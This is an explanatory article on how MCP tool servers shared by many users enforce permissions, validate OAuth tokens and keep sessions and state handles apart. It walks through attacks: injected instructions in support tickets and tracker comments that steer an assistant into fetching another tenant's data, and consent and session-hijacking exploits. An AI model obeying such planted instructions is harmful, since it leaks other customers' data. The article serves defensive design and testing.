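# Permission enforcement and session isolation in tool servers shared by many users of AI models

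## What does it mean to rely on a tool server to keep users apart?

A language model produces text, so it needs another program to read a calendar, query a database or close a bug report. A tool server is a program that offers the model a set of callable operations (tools) and carries them out on another system. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that AI applications could discover and call tools in a common way. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million by July 2026.

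A tool server on a network can simultaneously serve thousands of people who have different rights to the data behind it. Often the server's own code, together with the platform that runs it, has to ensure that one person's request never returns another person's data. Relying on a tool server to keep users apart means trusting that code to do so, usually without being able to inspect it.

### One tool call, step by step

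Suppose a company sells a project tracker, an online service where teams keep their tasks, files and deadlines, and runs an MCP server so that customers can reach the tracker from their AI assistants. Ana works at an engineering firm and may see only two of its projects, Harbour (number 4117) and Bridge (number 4120). Ben works at a law firm and may see only one of its projects, Merger (number 4171). The two firms are tenants of the tracker, meaning customers whose data must stay separate even though they share the service. Ana's and Ben's assistants connect to the same tool server at the same web address. This is an ordinary arrangement. Asana, for example, publishes a single address for its project tracker's MCP server and asks each person to sign in with their own account.

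Besides Ana, a request involves the AI application she types into (Claude Desktop, say, or the code editor Visual Studio Code), the model, the tool server, and the tracker behind it. Inside the application sits a component called a client, which handles the connection to one particular server. When Ana types "What is overdue on Harbour?", this happens:

1. The client has already asked the server for its list of tools. The server replied with each tool's name, a description, and the arguments it takes. One of them is `list_tasks`, which takes a project number and a status.
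2. The application gives the model Ana's question along with those descriptions. The model generates a call: `list_tasks`, project 4117, status "overdue". (The number came from an earlier call that listed Ana's projects.)
3. The client sends the call to the server and attaches Ana's access token, a time-limited credential that it received when she signed in and that shows what it may access on her behalf.
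4. The server establishes from the token that the caller is Ana, which is authentication, and decides whether Ana may read project 4117, which is authorization. Then it queries the tracker with a credential that it holds for the purpose.
5. The tracker returns the overdue tasks, and the server passes them to the client. The application adds them to the model's context, the body of text from which the model generates its next output, and the model writes Ana's answer.

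In the step 3 message, the model generated the tool name and arguments, and the client, which is conventional software, supplied the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send the token with every web request to a server that uses the protocol's sign-in scheme. The token gives the server some evidence of who is calling, backed by a sign-in procedure, but that procedure doesn't vouch for the model's request.

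Nobody in this chain has the whole picture. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application keeps the full conversation and the server gets only the information it needs. The server therefore has no means of determining whether Ana wanted Harbour's tasks or the model picked the wrong project. The tracker may have even less to go on. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, describe systems that authorize each request on the tool server's identity alone, with no view of the agent that started it. (A server can instead hold a separate credential for each user, and then the tracker can apply Ana's own permissions. A lot depends on which design the operator chose.)

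### The two promises

The operator of the shared server promises Ana and Ben two things, even if only implicitly. Every call will run with the caller's own permissions, and nothing from one user's session (the state the server keeps for that user's series of requests) will reach anyone else.

MCP does not enforce these promises for the operator. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves the implementation to developers, and the protocol's own authorization scheme is optional. GitHub's *How to build secure and scalable remote MCP servers* advises developers to confine every query, request to another service, cache lookup and log entry to the current user. It also warns that authenticating a user does not authorize them to access everything the server can reach.

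That gap is probably the easiest way to break the first promise. Say Ben asks about Merger, and the model swaps two digits and requests project 4117 instead of 4171. The server confirms that Ben's token is genuine and current, then runs the query with a shared credential that can open every project in the tracker. It never checks whether Ben has permission to see project 4117. The tracker accepts the credential and returns the rows, so Ben, a lawyer, can read the engineering firm's overdue tasks without any attack or leaked credential.

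The second promise can fail even where that comparison exists. Suppose the server keeps recent results in memory and stores each one under the text of the request. Ana's assistant calls a tool named `my_overdue_tasks`, which takes no arguments. The server checks her permissions, fetches her list and stores a copy. A minute later, Ben's assistant makes the identical call and gets Ana's copy, because the server checks permissions when it fetches a list but not when it returns a stored copy. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several related faults: applications that reuse one model context for different people, server processes that fail to reset between requests, and logs that expose one tenant's data to the administrators of another.

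Servers also keep longer-lived state, such as Ana's half-finished report. The server issues an identifier for it, called a state handle, and receives the handle back as an argument on later calls. If Ben sends a call with the handle for Ana's report, the server has to refuse it. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, gives the example of a shopping cart, whose identifier is no evidence that the agent presenting it may use the cart, so the server must check ownership on every call. The official Model Context Protocol guidance, *Security best practices*, suggests that the server store each piece of state under the user's identity plus the handle, and take that identity from the verified token, never from anything the client wrote.

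Even an established company's server can fail to keep users apart. UpGuard (2025), drawing on Asana's disclosure, reports that the company released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June identified a bug that could have exposed one customer's projects and tasks to MCP users at other customers. UpGuard found no indication that anyone exploited the bug or viewed the exposed data. Asana said roughly 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* (2025). SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), a security newsletter, attributed the problem to a logic flaw. Asana advised organisations to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that was not theirs.

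### Why the model cannot keep the promises

An operator can't replace any of these checks with an instruction to the model, such as "You are working for Ana. Request only Ana's projects," even though the model would comply most of the time.

The access token proves a user's identity to the tool server, and the client attaches it outside the part of the message that the model generates. The model can't provide this proof, because the text in its context doesn't establish who typed it. If every tool had a `user` argument and the model filled in "Ana", the server would be accepting a generated word as identification. Huang and colleagues observe that models often run as third-party or stateless services, and that developers cannot assume they will reliably preserve or forward a user's identity from one interaction to the next.

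The other arguments have the same weakness. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani et al., 2026) contrasts a model with a conventional client program. When Ana opens the tracker's website, the page's source code determines which project number goes into the request, and an attacker who wants a different number must change that code or steal her credential. A model samples its arguments from a probability distribution that depends on everything in its context. The same question can therefore produce different calls, and Ana's identity does not determine any of them.

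The model's context includes text that strangers wrote. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a customer who files a support ticket asking the agent to collect the logs from every data warehouse it can reach and upload them to the customer's address, supposedly to help with debugging. An agent that handles tickets may treat this as part of its job. Project trackers are exposed to the same attack because they largely contain text from other people. Willison (2025) relays a demonstration by the security firm Cato against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes workplace software. An outsider submits a malicious ticket, an employee invokes an AI action on it, and the hidden instructions run with the employee's privileges. The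 stolen data can end up in the attacker's ticket.

Now put that into the tracker. A subcontractor who may comment on Harbour leaves a comment telling any AI assistant to fetch the tasks of project 4171 and paste them below. Ana asks her assistant to summarise the comments, and the model generates a call for 4171, which is Ben's Merger project. If the server compares the call with Ana's permissions, it refuses, and this attack ends there. If the operator was counting on the model to ask only for Ana's projects, the law firm's tasks appear under a comment at the engineering firm. (A comment that named Bridge, which Ana may see, would be a harder case.)

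Stricter wording in the instruction doesn't solve this, because the instruction and the attacker's comment reach the model through the same channel. Baig and colleagues stress that a rule in the context is just more text, with no more authority than the hostile text. They accept that filters for injected instructions are worth having. But a filter or a well-trained model only lowers the rate of bad calls, and testing can only estimate that rate. If, hypothetically, one call in every 100,000 named the wrong project, a server handling a million calls a day would receive ten wrong requests daily, and some other component would have to stop each one.

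The second promise can't depend on the model either, and a recent change to MCP makes this easier to see. Until July 2026, a server could tie a user's state to a session identifier that the model never saw. The current version of the protocol replaces these sessions with state handles, which the model passes from call to call. This has advantages for the model's work, but a mistake by the model or an injected instruction can change the handle, because the model generates it as text.

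The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, so Ana could reject an odd request from her own assistant if she noticed it. This does not protect her from Ben's assistant, because Ben approves its calls. The usual security advice is therefore to have software that runs after the model decide whether a call is allowed. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends that developers implement authorization in the systems that receive the requests, and that those systems check every request against policy rather than rely on a model to judge which actions are allowed.

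### Why sharing the server creates the problem

Ana could avoid Ben altogether by running a tool server on her own laptop. In that arrangement the AI application starts the server as a local process and exchanges messages with it directly, and the server takes its credentials from its environment, for instance a setting that holds Ana's personal key to the tracker. Suppose its developer forgot every permission check. The server could still reach only what Ana's key can reach, because the tracker applies her permissions to that key. Its memory contains no other user's results to mix with hers. (This assumes the key is hers. With an administrator's key on the laptop, Ana could read her whole firm's projects.)

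Local servers have their own risks. The package may be malicious, or another program on the same machine may call the server. Huang and colleagues note that several agents and scripts on one computer often reuse the same server. These risks mostly threaten the person who installed the software, and they don't expose one customer's data to another.

A remote server changes this when it serves many people. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) explains that a local server shares a trust boundary with the application that launched it, whereas a server on the network takes on the authentication and access-control requirements of a conventional web application. The number of users matters more here than whether the server is remote. A remote server that only Ana uses needs protection from intruders, but it has no second user to confuse with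 her.

Code written for a single user may not be safe on a shared server. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026), MCP began as a local, single-user tool. Errico and colleagues report that its specification gained support for OAuth, the web's standard sign-in and token scheme, only in March 2025. A developer writing for one user could reasonably keep "the current token" in a single variable, but on a shared server that variable may hold the token of whoever called last.

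Credential isolation keeps credentials where neither the model nor the code it runs can read them, but it doesn't limit what the server does with them. In Baig and colleagues' threat model, the attacker never obtains the database credentials but can still steer the model into requests that the server carries out with them. Perfectly hidden credentials would not have stopped Ben from receiving project 4117, because the server itself used them to fetch the project.

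## How does a tool server know whose permissions to apply?

The access token is the server's only evidence of who is calling. The server must use it to decide whether the caller may access a particular record, then fetch that record from the tracker while keeping the request tied to that caller.

### Signing in

Ana adds the project tracker's tool server to her assistant. Her client has no token yet, so the server refuses its first request with status code 401, the web's code for a missing or invalid sign-in. The refusal includes the address of a short document that names the authorization server, the service that signs users in and issues access tokens. The tracker's maker may run both, but MCP separates the roles: the authorization server issues tokens, and the tool server checks them. Under the current rules of Model Context Protocol, sign-in then goes as follows:

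1. The client looks up the authorization server and presents a client ID, which identifies the application rather than the person using it.
2. The client generates a random secret and keeps it. It opens Ana's browser at the sign-in page and sends along a value computed from the secret, the address of the tool server it wants to use, and the permissions it is requesting.
3. Ana signs in and approves the request. The authorization server redirects her browser to the client with a one-time authorization code.
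4. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server. If the secret matches the value from step 2, the authorization server issues Ana's access token.

Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser cannot use it without the secret. This OAuth technique is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to stop if the authorization server does not support PKCE.

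### Checking the token

Many authorization servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens, which are sets of readable fields with a digital signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards, and IETF's *RFC 9068* requires such a token to name its issuer, its expiry time, its intended audience and its subject. Ana's token might name the tracker's sign-in service as issuer, noon as expiry, the tool server as audience, and her account as subject. The tool server then makes four checks:

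- It verifies the signature. The token's header identifies a key, as in the example in Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026), and the server finds that key in the list that the authorization server publishes. A valid signature means that nobody has changed the fields since the authorization server signed them, so Ben cannot replace his account number with Ana's.
- It compares the expiry time with the clock.
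- It compares the issuer with the authorization server that it relies on. Anyone can sign a token with a key of their own, so a good signature from the wrong issuer counts for nothing.
- It compares the audience with its own address.

Scalekit's *Announcing CIMD support for MCP Client registration* adds a check on the token's type field, which lets a server distinguish an access token from an ID token. Signing in can also produce an ID token, which identifies the user to the client but is not meant to grant access.

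The audience check stops a token issued for one server from being used at another. Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Suppose the tracker relies on the same outside identity provider as a meeting-notes tool server that Ana also uses. Her notes token has a genuine signature, the right issuer, a future expiry time and her account number. If a thief breaks into the notes company and sends that token to the tracker's tool server, only the audience field shows that it was issued for a different server. Campbell (2019) writes in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* that one assumption behind the safety of bearer tokens is that each is valid only at a specific resource.

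A tool server depends on the client and the authorization server to obtain tokens issued specifically for it. *RFC 8707*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines the parameter with which a client names the service it wants a token for, and MCP clients must send it. But according to the IETF draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), deployed authorization servers may ignore the parameter and issue a token that isn't restricted to any service, and the client has no standard way to find out. MCP still requires the tool server to reject a token that does not name it as audience, unless it can verify in some other way that the token was meant for it. An operator whose sign-in provider omits the audience therefore has to fix the provider, find another way to verify tokens, or turn users away, rather than take the easier but wrong course of switching off the check.

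### Why a scope doesn't settle the matter

A token may also list OAuth scopes, which are named permissions such as `tasks:read` that Ana approved at sign-in. If a call needs a permission that the token lacks, the server should respond with HTTP 403 and name the missing scopes. The client can then ask Ana to approve them and retry the call, so she can start with few permissions and add more later.

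Ben's token also lists `tasks:read`. When his assistant asks for Ana's project 4117 by mistake, the token passes all four checks and its scope covers reading tasks. The server still has to refuse because Ben is not a member of Harbour. Membership is recorded in the tracker, not in his token.

A scope limits what an application may do for a user. A user's entitlement, the full set of tenants or records that the user may reach, is a separate matter, and a call has to satisfy both:

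*allow the call only if the token's scopes cover the operation, and this user may currently perform that operation on this record.*

The server should also enforce the limits a user sets on her assistant. Ana can edit Harbour's tasks in her browser, but if she approved only `tasks:read` for her assistant, the server should refuse the assistant's edits.

The operator could put the record into the scope, as in `project:4117:read`. MCP's rules allow this, since a server may work out the required scopes from a call's arguments. It might suit a service with a few large resources. But the list of scopes in a token stays fixed until the token expires. If Harbour's manager removes Ana at 11:00 and her token runs until noon, a server that checks only the token gives her another hour of access. A firm with thousands of projects would also need very long tokens or constant approval prompts. The server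 still needs to look up current permissions, or leave the decision to a system that does.

### Making the call to the tracker

After these checks, the tool server must select a credential to query the tracker. Operators have three main designs, which differ in what happens when a programmer forgets something.

With a shared credential, the server uses one key with broad access for all its users. The tracker checks only that key and returns whatever the server requests, so the tool server has to enforce each user's permissions itself by including the caller's limits in every query. If a developer adds a tool called `export_attachments` and leaves out the membership check, anyone who can sign in can export any file from any tenant. Correct checks in the other tools don't prevent this, and each new tool is another chance to make the same mistake.

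One reason to choose this design is that an internal database may not distinguish between individual users. Another is that one key is easy to set up and replace. Operators can reduce the damage by keeping a separate key for each tenant. The missing check would then expose Harbour's files to Ana's colleagues but not to Ben's law firm, provided that the server uses the verified token to choose the key. Either way, the keys are a target for attackers. GitHub recommends storing keys in a dedicated secrets service rather than in environment variables, which tend to leak into logs and are hard to replace.

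With a per-user credential, Ana also authorizes the tool server at the tracker, and the server stores a tracker token that carries only her permissions. The server uses this token whenever she calls a tool, and the tracker makes the final decision on access. If `export_attachments` lacks its membership check and Ben requests a Harbour file, the server sends the request with Ben's tracker token and the tracker refuses it.

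The token lookup is still a weak point. If a fault makes the server fetch Ana's tracker token for Ben's call, Ben gets access to the two projects that Ana's token covers, though not to the whole tracker. A store of users' tokens is also a target for thieves, and requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate to the tracker.

Delegated access of this kind is common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found that 81 of the 119 servers in its test set acted as OAuth clients of another service, which normally gives the server an upstream token for each user. Outsiders could register with and test all 119, so the share among companies' internal servers may well be different.

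With token exchange, the tool server doesn't need to keep that store. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardised the procedure. The tool server sends Ana's incoming token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and names the system it wants to call. The authorization server validates Ana's token, applies its policy for that system, and issues a new token to use with it. The new token can carry fewer permissions than the original. In the standard's worked example, it lasts one minute.

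The tracker again decides whether Ana may read a particular record, now within limits that the authorization server has put in the new token. If the tool server omits a membership check, it therefore exposes no more than Ben's own permissions allow. The dangerous omission would now be in the authorization server, because if it lets callers exchange tokens without proving who they are, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so cancelling Ana's original token does not necessarily cancel the new one, which is a good reason for one-minute lifetimes.

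The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only Ana, so the tracker cannot distinguish the tool server from her. Under delegation, it identifies Ana as the subject and the tool server as the party acting for her, so the tracker's log can separate what she did in her browser from what her assistant did. Support for recording the acting party is uneven. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards provide the necessary components but no consistent way to represent that party across token types.

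Token exchange looks like the best of these designs where it is available, but it needs an authorization server that will issue tokens the tracker accepts. When the tool server and the tracker belong to different companies, such a server often doesn't exist, so per-user credentials are the practical choice. A shared credential should have a specific justification, because it removes the only independent check on the tool server's code.

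### Why not simply forward Ana's token?

In token passthrough, the client obtains a token that the tracker accepts, and the tool server forwards it unchanged. The tracker applies Ana's own permissions, and the server doesn't store credentials or exchange tokens. This shortcut seems to offer the benefit of per-user credentials with no extra work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a tool server from accepting tokens issued for another service or passing on the token it received from the client. The first reason in its security guidance concerns a token's audience, the service it was issued for. To forward a tracker token, the tool server would have to accept one, and so give up the check that stopped the thief with Ana's notes token. Any tracker token leaked from any application would then work at the tool server too.

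Passthrough also lets callers bypass the tool server. If the server limits how fast callers may download files, anyone holding the forwarded token can avoid the limit by going straight to the tracker. Incidents are harder to investigate, because the tracker's log may attribute requests to a different source from the server that sent them. The tracker may also accept a token on the assumption that the tool server validated it, when the server only relayed it.

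Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes an unnamed operator's production MCP server whose token contained the user's name and access key for the system behind the server. An attacker who obtained the token could call that system without going through the server.

The rule makes no exception for a company that runs both the tool server and the tracker, even if the server is a pure relay with no controls to bypass. The reason given in MCP's guidance is that such a server may need controls later, and separate audiences make them easier to add. This argument from convenience is weaker than the others, but a relay that accepts the tracker's tokens also has no way to reject one that came from somewhere else.

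### The consent attack

A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The server that fetched Harbour's tasks for Ben is a simple example. MCP's documents use the term mainly for an attack on sign-in in which the server gives a stranger a valid token in Ana's name.

The attack depends on a common workaround. AI applications need a client ID at every authorization server they connect to, and nobody can register all of them by hand. Dynamic client registration lets an unknown application request an ID and receive it immediately, but many established services don't offer it. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization endpoints and found that 27 supported it.

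Suppose the tracker's sign-in service does not let AI applications register themselves. The tool server's operator registers the tool server there once, by hand, under a single fixed client ID. The tool server then works as a proxy. It acts as an authorization server itself, registers any AI application that asks, and sends users on to the tracker's sign-in service. To the tracker, every application behind the proxy looks like the same client.

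Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that together make the attack possible:

1. The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the tracker's sign-in service.
2. The proxy lets applications register themselves dynamically.
3. The tracker's sign-in service sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, and skips the question when the same client ID comes back.
4. The proxy does not ask the user to approve each new application before relaying her.

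Ana connected her assistant last month, so her browser holds the cookie. An attacker registers an application with the proxy, lists an address on his own machine to receive authorization codes, and emails Ana a link that starts a sign-in for that application. When she clicks it, the proxy sends her to the tracker's sign-in service under the fixed client ID. The service finds the cookie, so it doesn't prompt her, and it returns a code to the proxy. The proxy completes the sign-in and sends its own code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges that code for an access token.

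PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker's application started the sign-in and holds the matching secret. The later checks also pass, because the token has a valid signature, the right issuer and audience, and Ana's account as its subject. The server looks up her tracker credential, the tracker applies her permissions correctly, and the attacker reads Harbour and Bridge.

To prevent this, the proxy must ask for consent itself, separately for each application. It must keep a list of the applications each user has approved and check it before sending anyone to the tracker. Its consent page must show the application's name, the scopes it wants and the address that will receive the result. That address must exactly match the registered one. Ana would then see an unfamiliar application asking for access and could decline.

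Such a consent page can also fail. Obsidian Security got around the one on the MCP server run by Square, the payments company. The attacker opened the consent page in his own browser, approved it, and copied the resulting link to Square's sign-in service. He sent that link to the victim, who never saw the consent page. One click gave the attacker access to the merchant's profile, transaction history and bank account details. The attack worked because the proxy did not check that the same browser had approved the consent page and finished the sign-in.

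The proxy can make that check by setting a cookie when the user approves and verifying it when she returns from the tracker's sign-in service. But an attacker who controls another site under the same domain may be able to plant his own cookie in her browser, so MCP's guidance also calls for a cookie name prefix that restricts the cookie to a single host.

Square's first fix restricted the addresses that new applications could register, but applications registered earlier could still carry out the attack. Obsidian Security reported its findings to several companies in July and August 2025, and the companies had fixed the flaws by late September.

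### How the rules changed

MCP launched in November 2024 with no authorization framework (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The first rules, dated 26 March 2025, adopted OAuth 2.1 and made PKCE compulsory (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They allowed the tool server to be its own authorization server and to hold users' tokens for third-party services. Servers had to validate tokens, but the text had no explicit rule about a token's audience, meaning the service it was issued for, though it referred developers to OAuth's general security advice. A developer could therefore have followed the protocol's wording and still accepted a token meant for another service.

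The revision of 18 June 2025 closed that gap (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It made the tool server responsible for checking tokens issued by an authorization server, required it to confirm that each token was meant for it, and banned it from passing those tokens on to other services. Clients now had to name the intended server when they requested a token, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to the official list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

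On 25 November 2025, a revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended a new kind of client ID, the web address of a document in which the application's maker describes it. An authorization server can then judge an application by the domain that hosts its document. The revision also made dynamic registration optional, where it had previously been recommended, and let servers request additional scopes as needed. Obsidian Security dates the explicit guidance on the consent attack to the same day, about two months after the companies had fixed their servers.

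The revision of 28 July 2026 is the current one. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists three main changes to authorization:

- If an authorization server includes its own identifier when it returns a code, the client must compare it with the one it recorded at the start of the sign-in. This counters the mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks a client into sending it a code from an honest one.
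- A client must store its registration details under the authorization server that issued them and never reuse them at another.
- Dynamic client registration is now deprecated, and its removal can come no sooner than twelve months after the deprecation.

The maintainers explain in Model Context Protocol (2026) that mix-up attacks are more common where one client deals with many servers, as in MCP. Authorization servers don't yet have to send the identifier, although the maintainers expect to require it later. Until then, a client can follow the rule and still be unprotected if the authorization server neither sends the identifier nor advertises support for it.

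The same revision removes sessions, but this hardly affects sign-in because every request already carried the token. According to Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, the authorization changes mostly formalise what mature systems were already doing. Descope, which sells identity software, gives more weight to an official extension for companies. The extension lets an administrator set a policy with the company's sign-in provider, which then vouches for employees to each tool server's authorization server, so employees no longer have to approve every connection themselves.

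Authorization has stayed optional through all these revisions, so a server with no sign-in can still conform to the protocol. Dhamsania also warns that servers from the first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. New mechanisms spread slowly too. When Obsidian Security checked 78 MCP authorization servers for the new kind of client ID, three supported it. An operator can therefore learn little about which checks a server performs from a claim that it supports MCP, and has to test them.

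### Refusals to test

A tester should first make an ordinary call with Ana's valid token and confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise, a broken server that refuses every call will appear to be working correctly. The tester should then request project 4117 with Ben's token, and this call must fail even though the token is valid. The remaining tests present a missing or bad token, and the server should answer each with code 401.

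| Test | What to send | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No token | A real tool call, as well as a request for the list of tools | The server protects the connection or the list but not the calls |
| Expired token | A token that worked earlier, well past its expiry time | The server never compares the expiry time with the clock |
| Altered token | Ben's token with Ana's account as the subject and the old signature | The server reads the fields without verifying the signature |
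| Token issued for another service | A current token for Ana from the same authorization server, with a different audience | The server accepts any token from an issuer it recognises |

The token in the last test has to be valid in every respect except its audience. If the tester uses one from an unrelated sign-in service, the server will reject it for its issuer or signature, and the audience check may never run.

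The tester should also check the tracker's log. MCP requires a server to validate the token before processing the request, so a server that queries the tracker and then returns 401 fails the test. If the tool deleted tasks, the task would be gone before the server returned the error.

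## How are users' sessions separated, and how do they get mixed up?

A server can pass all of those token tests and still give Ana's work to Ben if it identifies him correctly but then opens stored state that belongs to her. That state may include half-finished reports, an open web browser or a database transaction, and the server needs a way to find the right item when the next request arrives.

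Session IDs separated users' sessions until the July 2026 revision. Servers and clients on older versions still use them, and some of their faults reappear in the mechanisms that replaced them.

### Session IDs

Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), part of the version of 25 November 2025, sets out how a session runs:

1. Ana's client sends an `initialize` request, in which the two sides agree on a protocol version and optional features.
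2. The server may generate a session ID and return it in a header, a labelled field that accompanies a web response.
3. The client must attach that header to every later request, and the server uses the ID to find Ana's stored state.
4. The client can end the session with a delete request. The server can also end it at any time, after which it answers that ID with status code 404 and the client has to start again.

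Each request therefore carries both an access token and a session ID. The token shows who is calling, while the ID only selects which state to open. Suppose Ben finds Ana's session ID in a shared log and sends it with his own token. The server verifies his token and confirms that the session exists, but doesn't check that the session belongs to him, so it continues with Ana's report.

Random session IDs stop Ben from guessing Ana's, but they don't help once a log or network trace has exposed her ID. Model Context Protocol's security guidance for that version forbade servers to use sessions for authentication. It also advised them, as it does for handles today, to store state under the key `<user_id>:<session_id>`, using the verified user's ID. If Ben presents Ana's session ID, 1868, the server looks for `ben:1868` and finds nothing. This is safer than looking up the session ID alone and then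 comparing owners, because a developer can forget the comparison but can't fetch the state without the full key.

MCP's own Python software development kit (SDK), a library for building servers and clients, had this flaw. OSV's *HTTP transports serve session requests without verifying the authenticated principal* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the SDK looked up sessions by ID alone. Anyone with a valid token of their own and Ana's session ID could send messages into her session. The reply went to the intruder on the newer of two connection methods, while on the older one it went to Ana's client as an answer to something she had never asked. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the flaw was published on 15 July 2026 and rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10.

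Version 1.27.2 of the SDK records who created each session. Any other caller now gets the same 404 response as for a session that doesn't exist, so they can't tell whether the ID is real. But the SDK identifies callers by their OAuth client ID, plus the token's issuer and subject if the operator's token-checking code supplies them. Ana and Ben may well use the same hosted assistant, which has one client ID for all its users. If the operator's code leaves out the subject, the upgraded SDK still treats them as one caller.

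An intruder could also use a session ID to plant text. Large services run several copies of a server, and these copies may share a queue of outgoing messages, sorted by session ID. The November 2025 guidance describes an attack in which the intruder sends a message with Ana's session ID to one copy, which puts it in the queue. The copy that holds Ana's connection collects the message and delivers it to her client as a delayed response. Her client then acts on the hostile text, which appears to come from a server she trusts.

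### What replaced them

The final version of 28 July 2026 removed both the `initialize` exchange and the session ID. Each request now carries the protocol version and a description of the client's features, along with the access token as before, so any copy of the server can answer it without knowing what came earlier. According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes, this version also removed resumable streams, which let a client reconnect and collect messages it had missed. The planted-text attack could exploit these streams.

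Servers that need to keep information between calls now use state handles, such as `rpt_7f3k` for Ana's report. MCP has no special type for these handles, so software that processes a call receives them as ordinary text.

Some tools need an answer from the user halfway through a call. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to clear out Harbour, and the `delete_tasks` tool needs her to confirm the deletion of three tasks. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let the server hold a connection open while she decided. Under the protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead ends the call with a result that contains the question. It may add a field called `requestState`, containing whatever it needs to resume. Ana's client asks her, then repeats the original call with her answer and an exact copy of that field, and the server stores nothing in the meantime.

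Under this arrangement, the client holds the server's state. The release candidate's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), illustrated this with a request to delete three files. It encoded the state, a step number and the three file names, in base64, which anyone can decode. If a real server worked that way, a client could change the file names after the user had approved the deletion.

The final specification shows an encrypted, tamper-evident value in that position. Servers must treat returned state as input that an attacker controls. If the state can affect authorization, access to data or business logic, servers must also protect it with a cryptographic code that reveals any change.

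Such a code proves that the server wrote the state, but not which user it was for, so the code would still be valid if Ben sent back Ana's state unaltered. The final rules therefore recommend that servers put the user, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request inside the protected state, and check all three when it returns. Tamper protection is compulsory where it applies, but these checks are only recommended, so a server can conform to MCP and still accept Ana's state from Ben. Even with the checks, Ana can send the same state twice before it expires, so a server that redeems one-time vouchers has to record which ones it has already redeemed.

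Some results now carry a cache label that specifies whether clients and intermediaries may share a stored copy between users. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), any client or shared gateway may serve a copy marked `public` to anyone. A copy marked `private` must stay with the authorization context that fetched it, so a different access token needs a different cache. The labels apply to lists of tools, prompts and resources, and to the contents of resources (readable items such as files).

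A wrong caching label can bypass a correct permission check. If a developer marks a Harbour file `public`, a gateway in front of the server may give Ben its stored copy. The server never receives Ben's request, so it can't check his permission. An earlier Model Context Protocol proposal treated a missing label as `public`, but the final caching rules require servers to supply the label and set no such default. The Python SDK marks everything `private` and immediately out of date unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

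### The argument over removing sessions

In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, Alexander (2026) argues that sessions never had a settled meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. Most desktop applications kept one open from launch until they closed, and web applications typically opened one per page load. So a server that kept a shopping cart in the session could lose it before the next call, or share it among every conversation in the window.

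Sessions also tied all of a server's state together. In Alexander's example, an assistant sends several sub-agents shopping, and they should fill one cart but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they overwrite each other's browsing, and if they have separate sessions, they get separate carts. With handles, the assistant passes one cart handle to all of them and lets each create a browser. Handles also stay in the saved conversation, so a user who reopens it later can carry on. The maintainers' release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), similarly argues that the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another.

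Alexander reports a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly chosen open-source server repositories. In 90.0% of them, the application code made no reference to session IDs, and only 2.5% stored application state under a session ID.

Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri are security researchers at Akamai, which sells protection for this kind of traffic. In *The New MCP Specification*, written before the final release, they agree that the revision ends the hijacking of protocol sessions and limits unprompted messages from servers. But they object that servers now give identifiers and workflow state to the client and can't trust what it sends back. The specification warns developers to verify that state but doesn't prescribe a method. They also point to the metadata field on each request, where a client can write `"tenant": "admin"`. The field is unsigned, so a server that relies on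 it will give the client another tenant's data.

Alexander answers that the check was always necessary: "Possession is not authorization." The Python flaw supports this, since session IDs did not protect servers that omitted the comparison. Still, the Akamai researchers are right that the work of checking has moved. One release of the Python SDK added the missing comparison for every server that installed it. No SDK can do the same for handles, because it can't distinguish a handle from a project name, so each tool's author has to write the check. Request state is an exception because the Python SDK seals it before sending it and verifies it on return, as Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documents.

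Alexander sees an advantage in letting users hand work to a colleague by passing on a handle, but the official guidance recommends that servers reject a handle from anyone but its owner. To allow sharing, a server has to keep a list of permitted users for each item and check it on every call, as an online document service does.

| Risk under session IDs | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A stolen ID opens another user's state | Continues with state handles, and with request state that doesn't identify its user |
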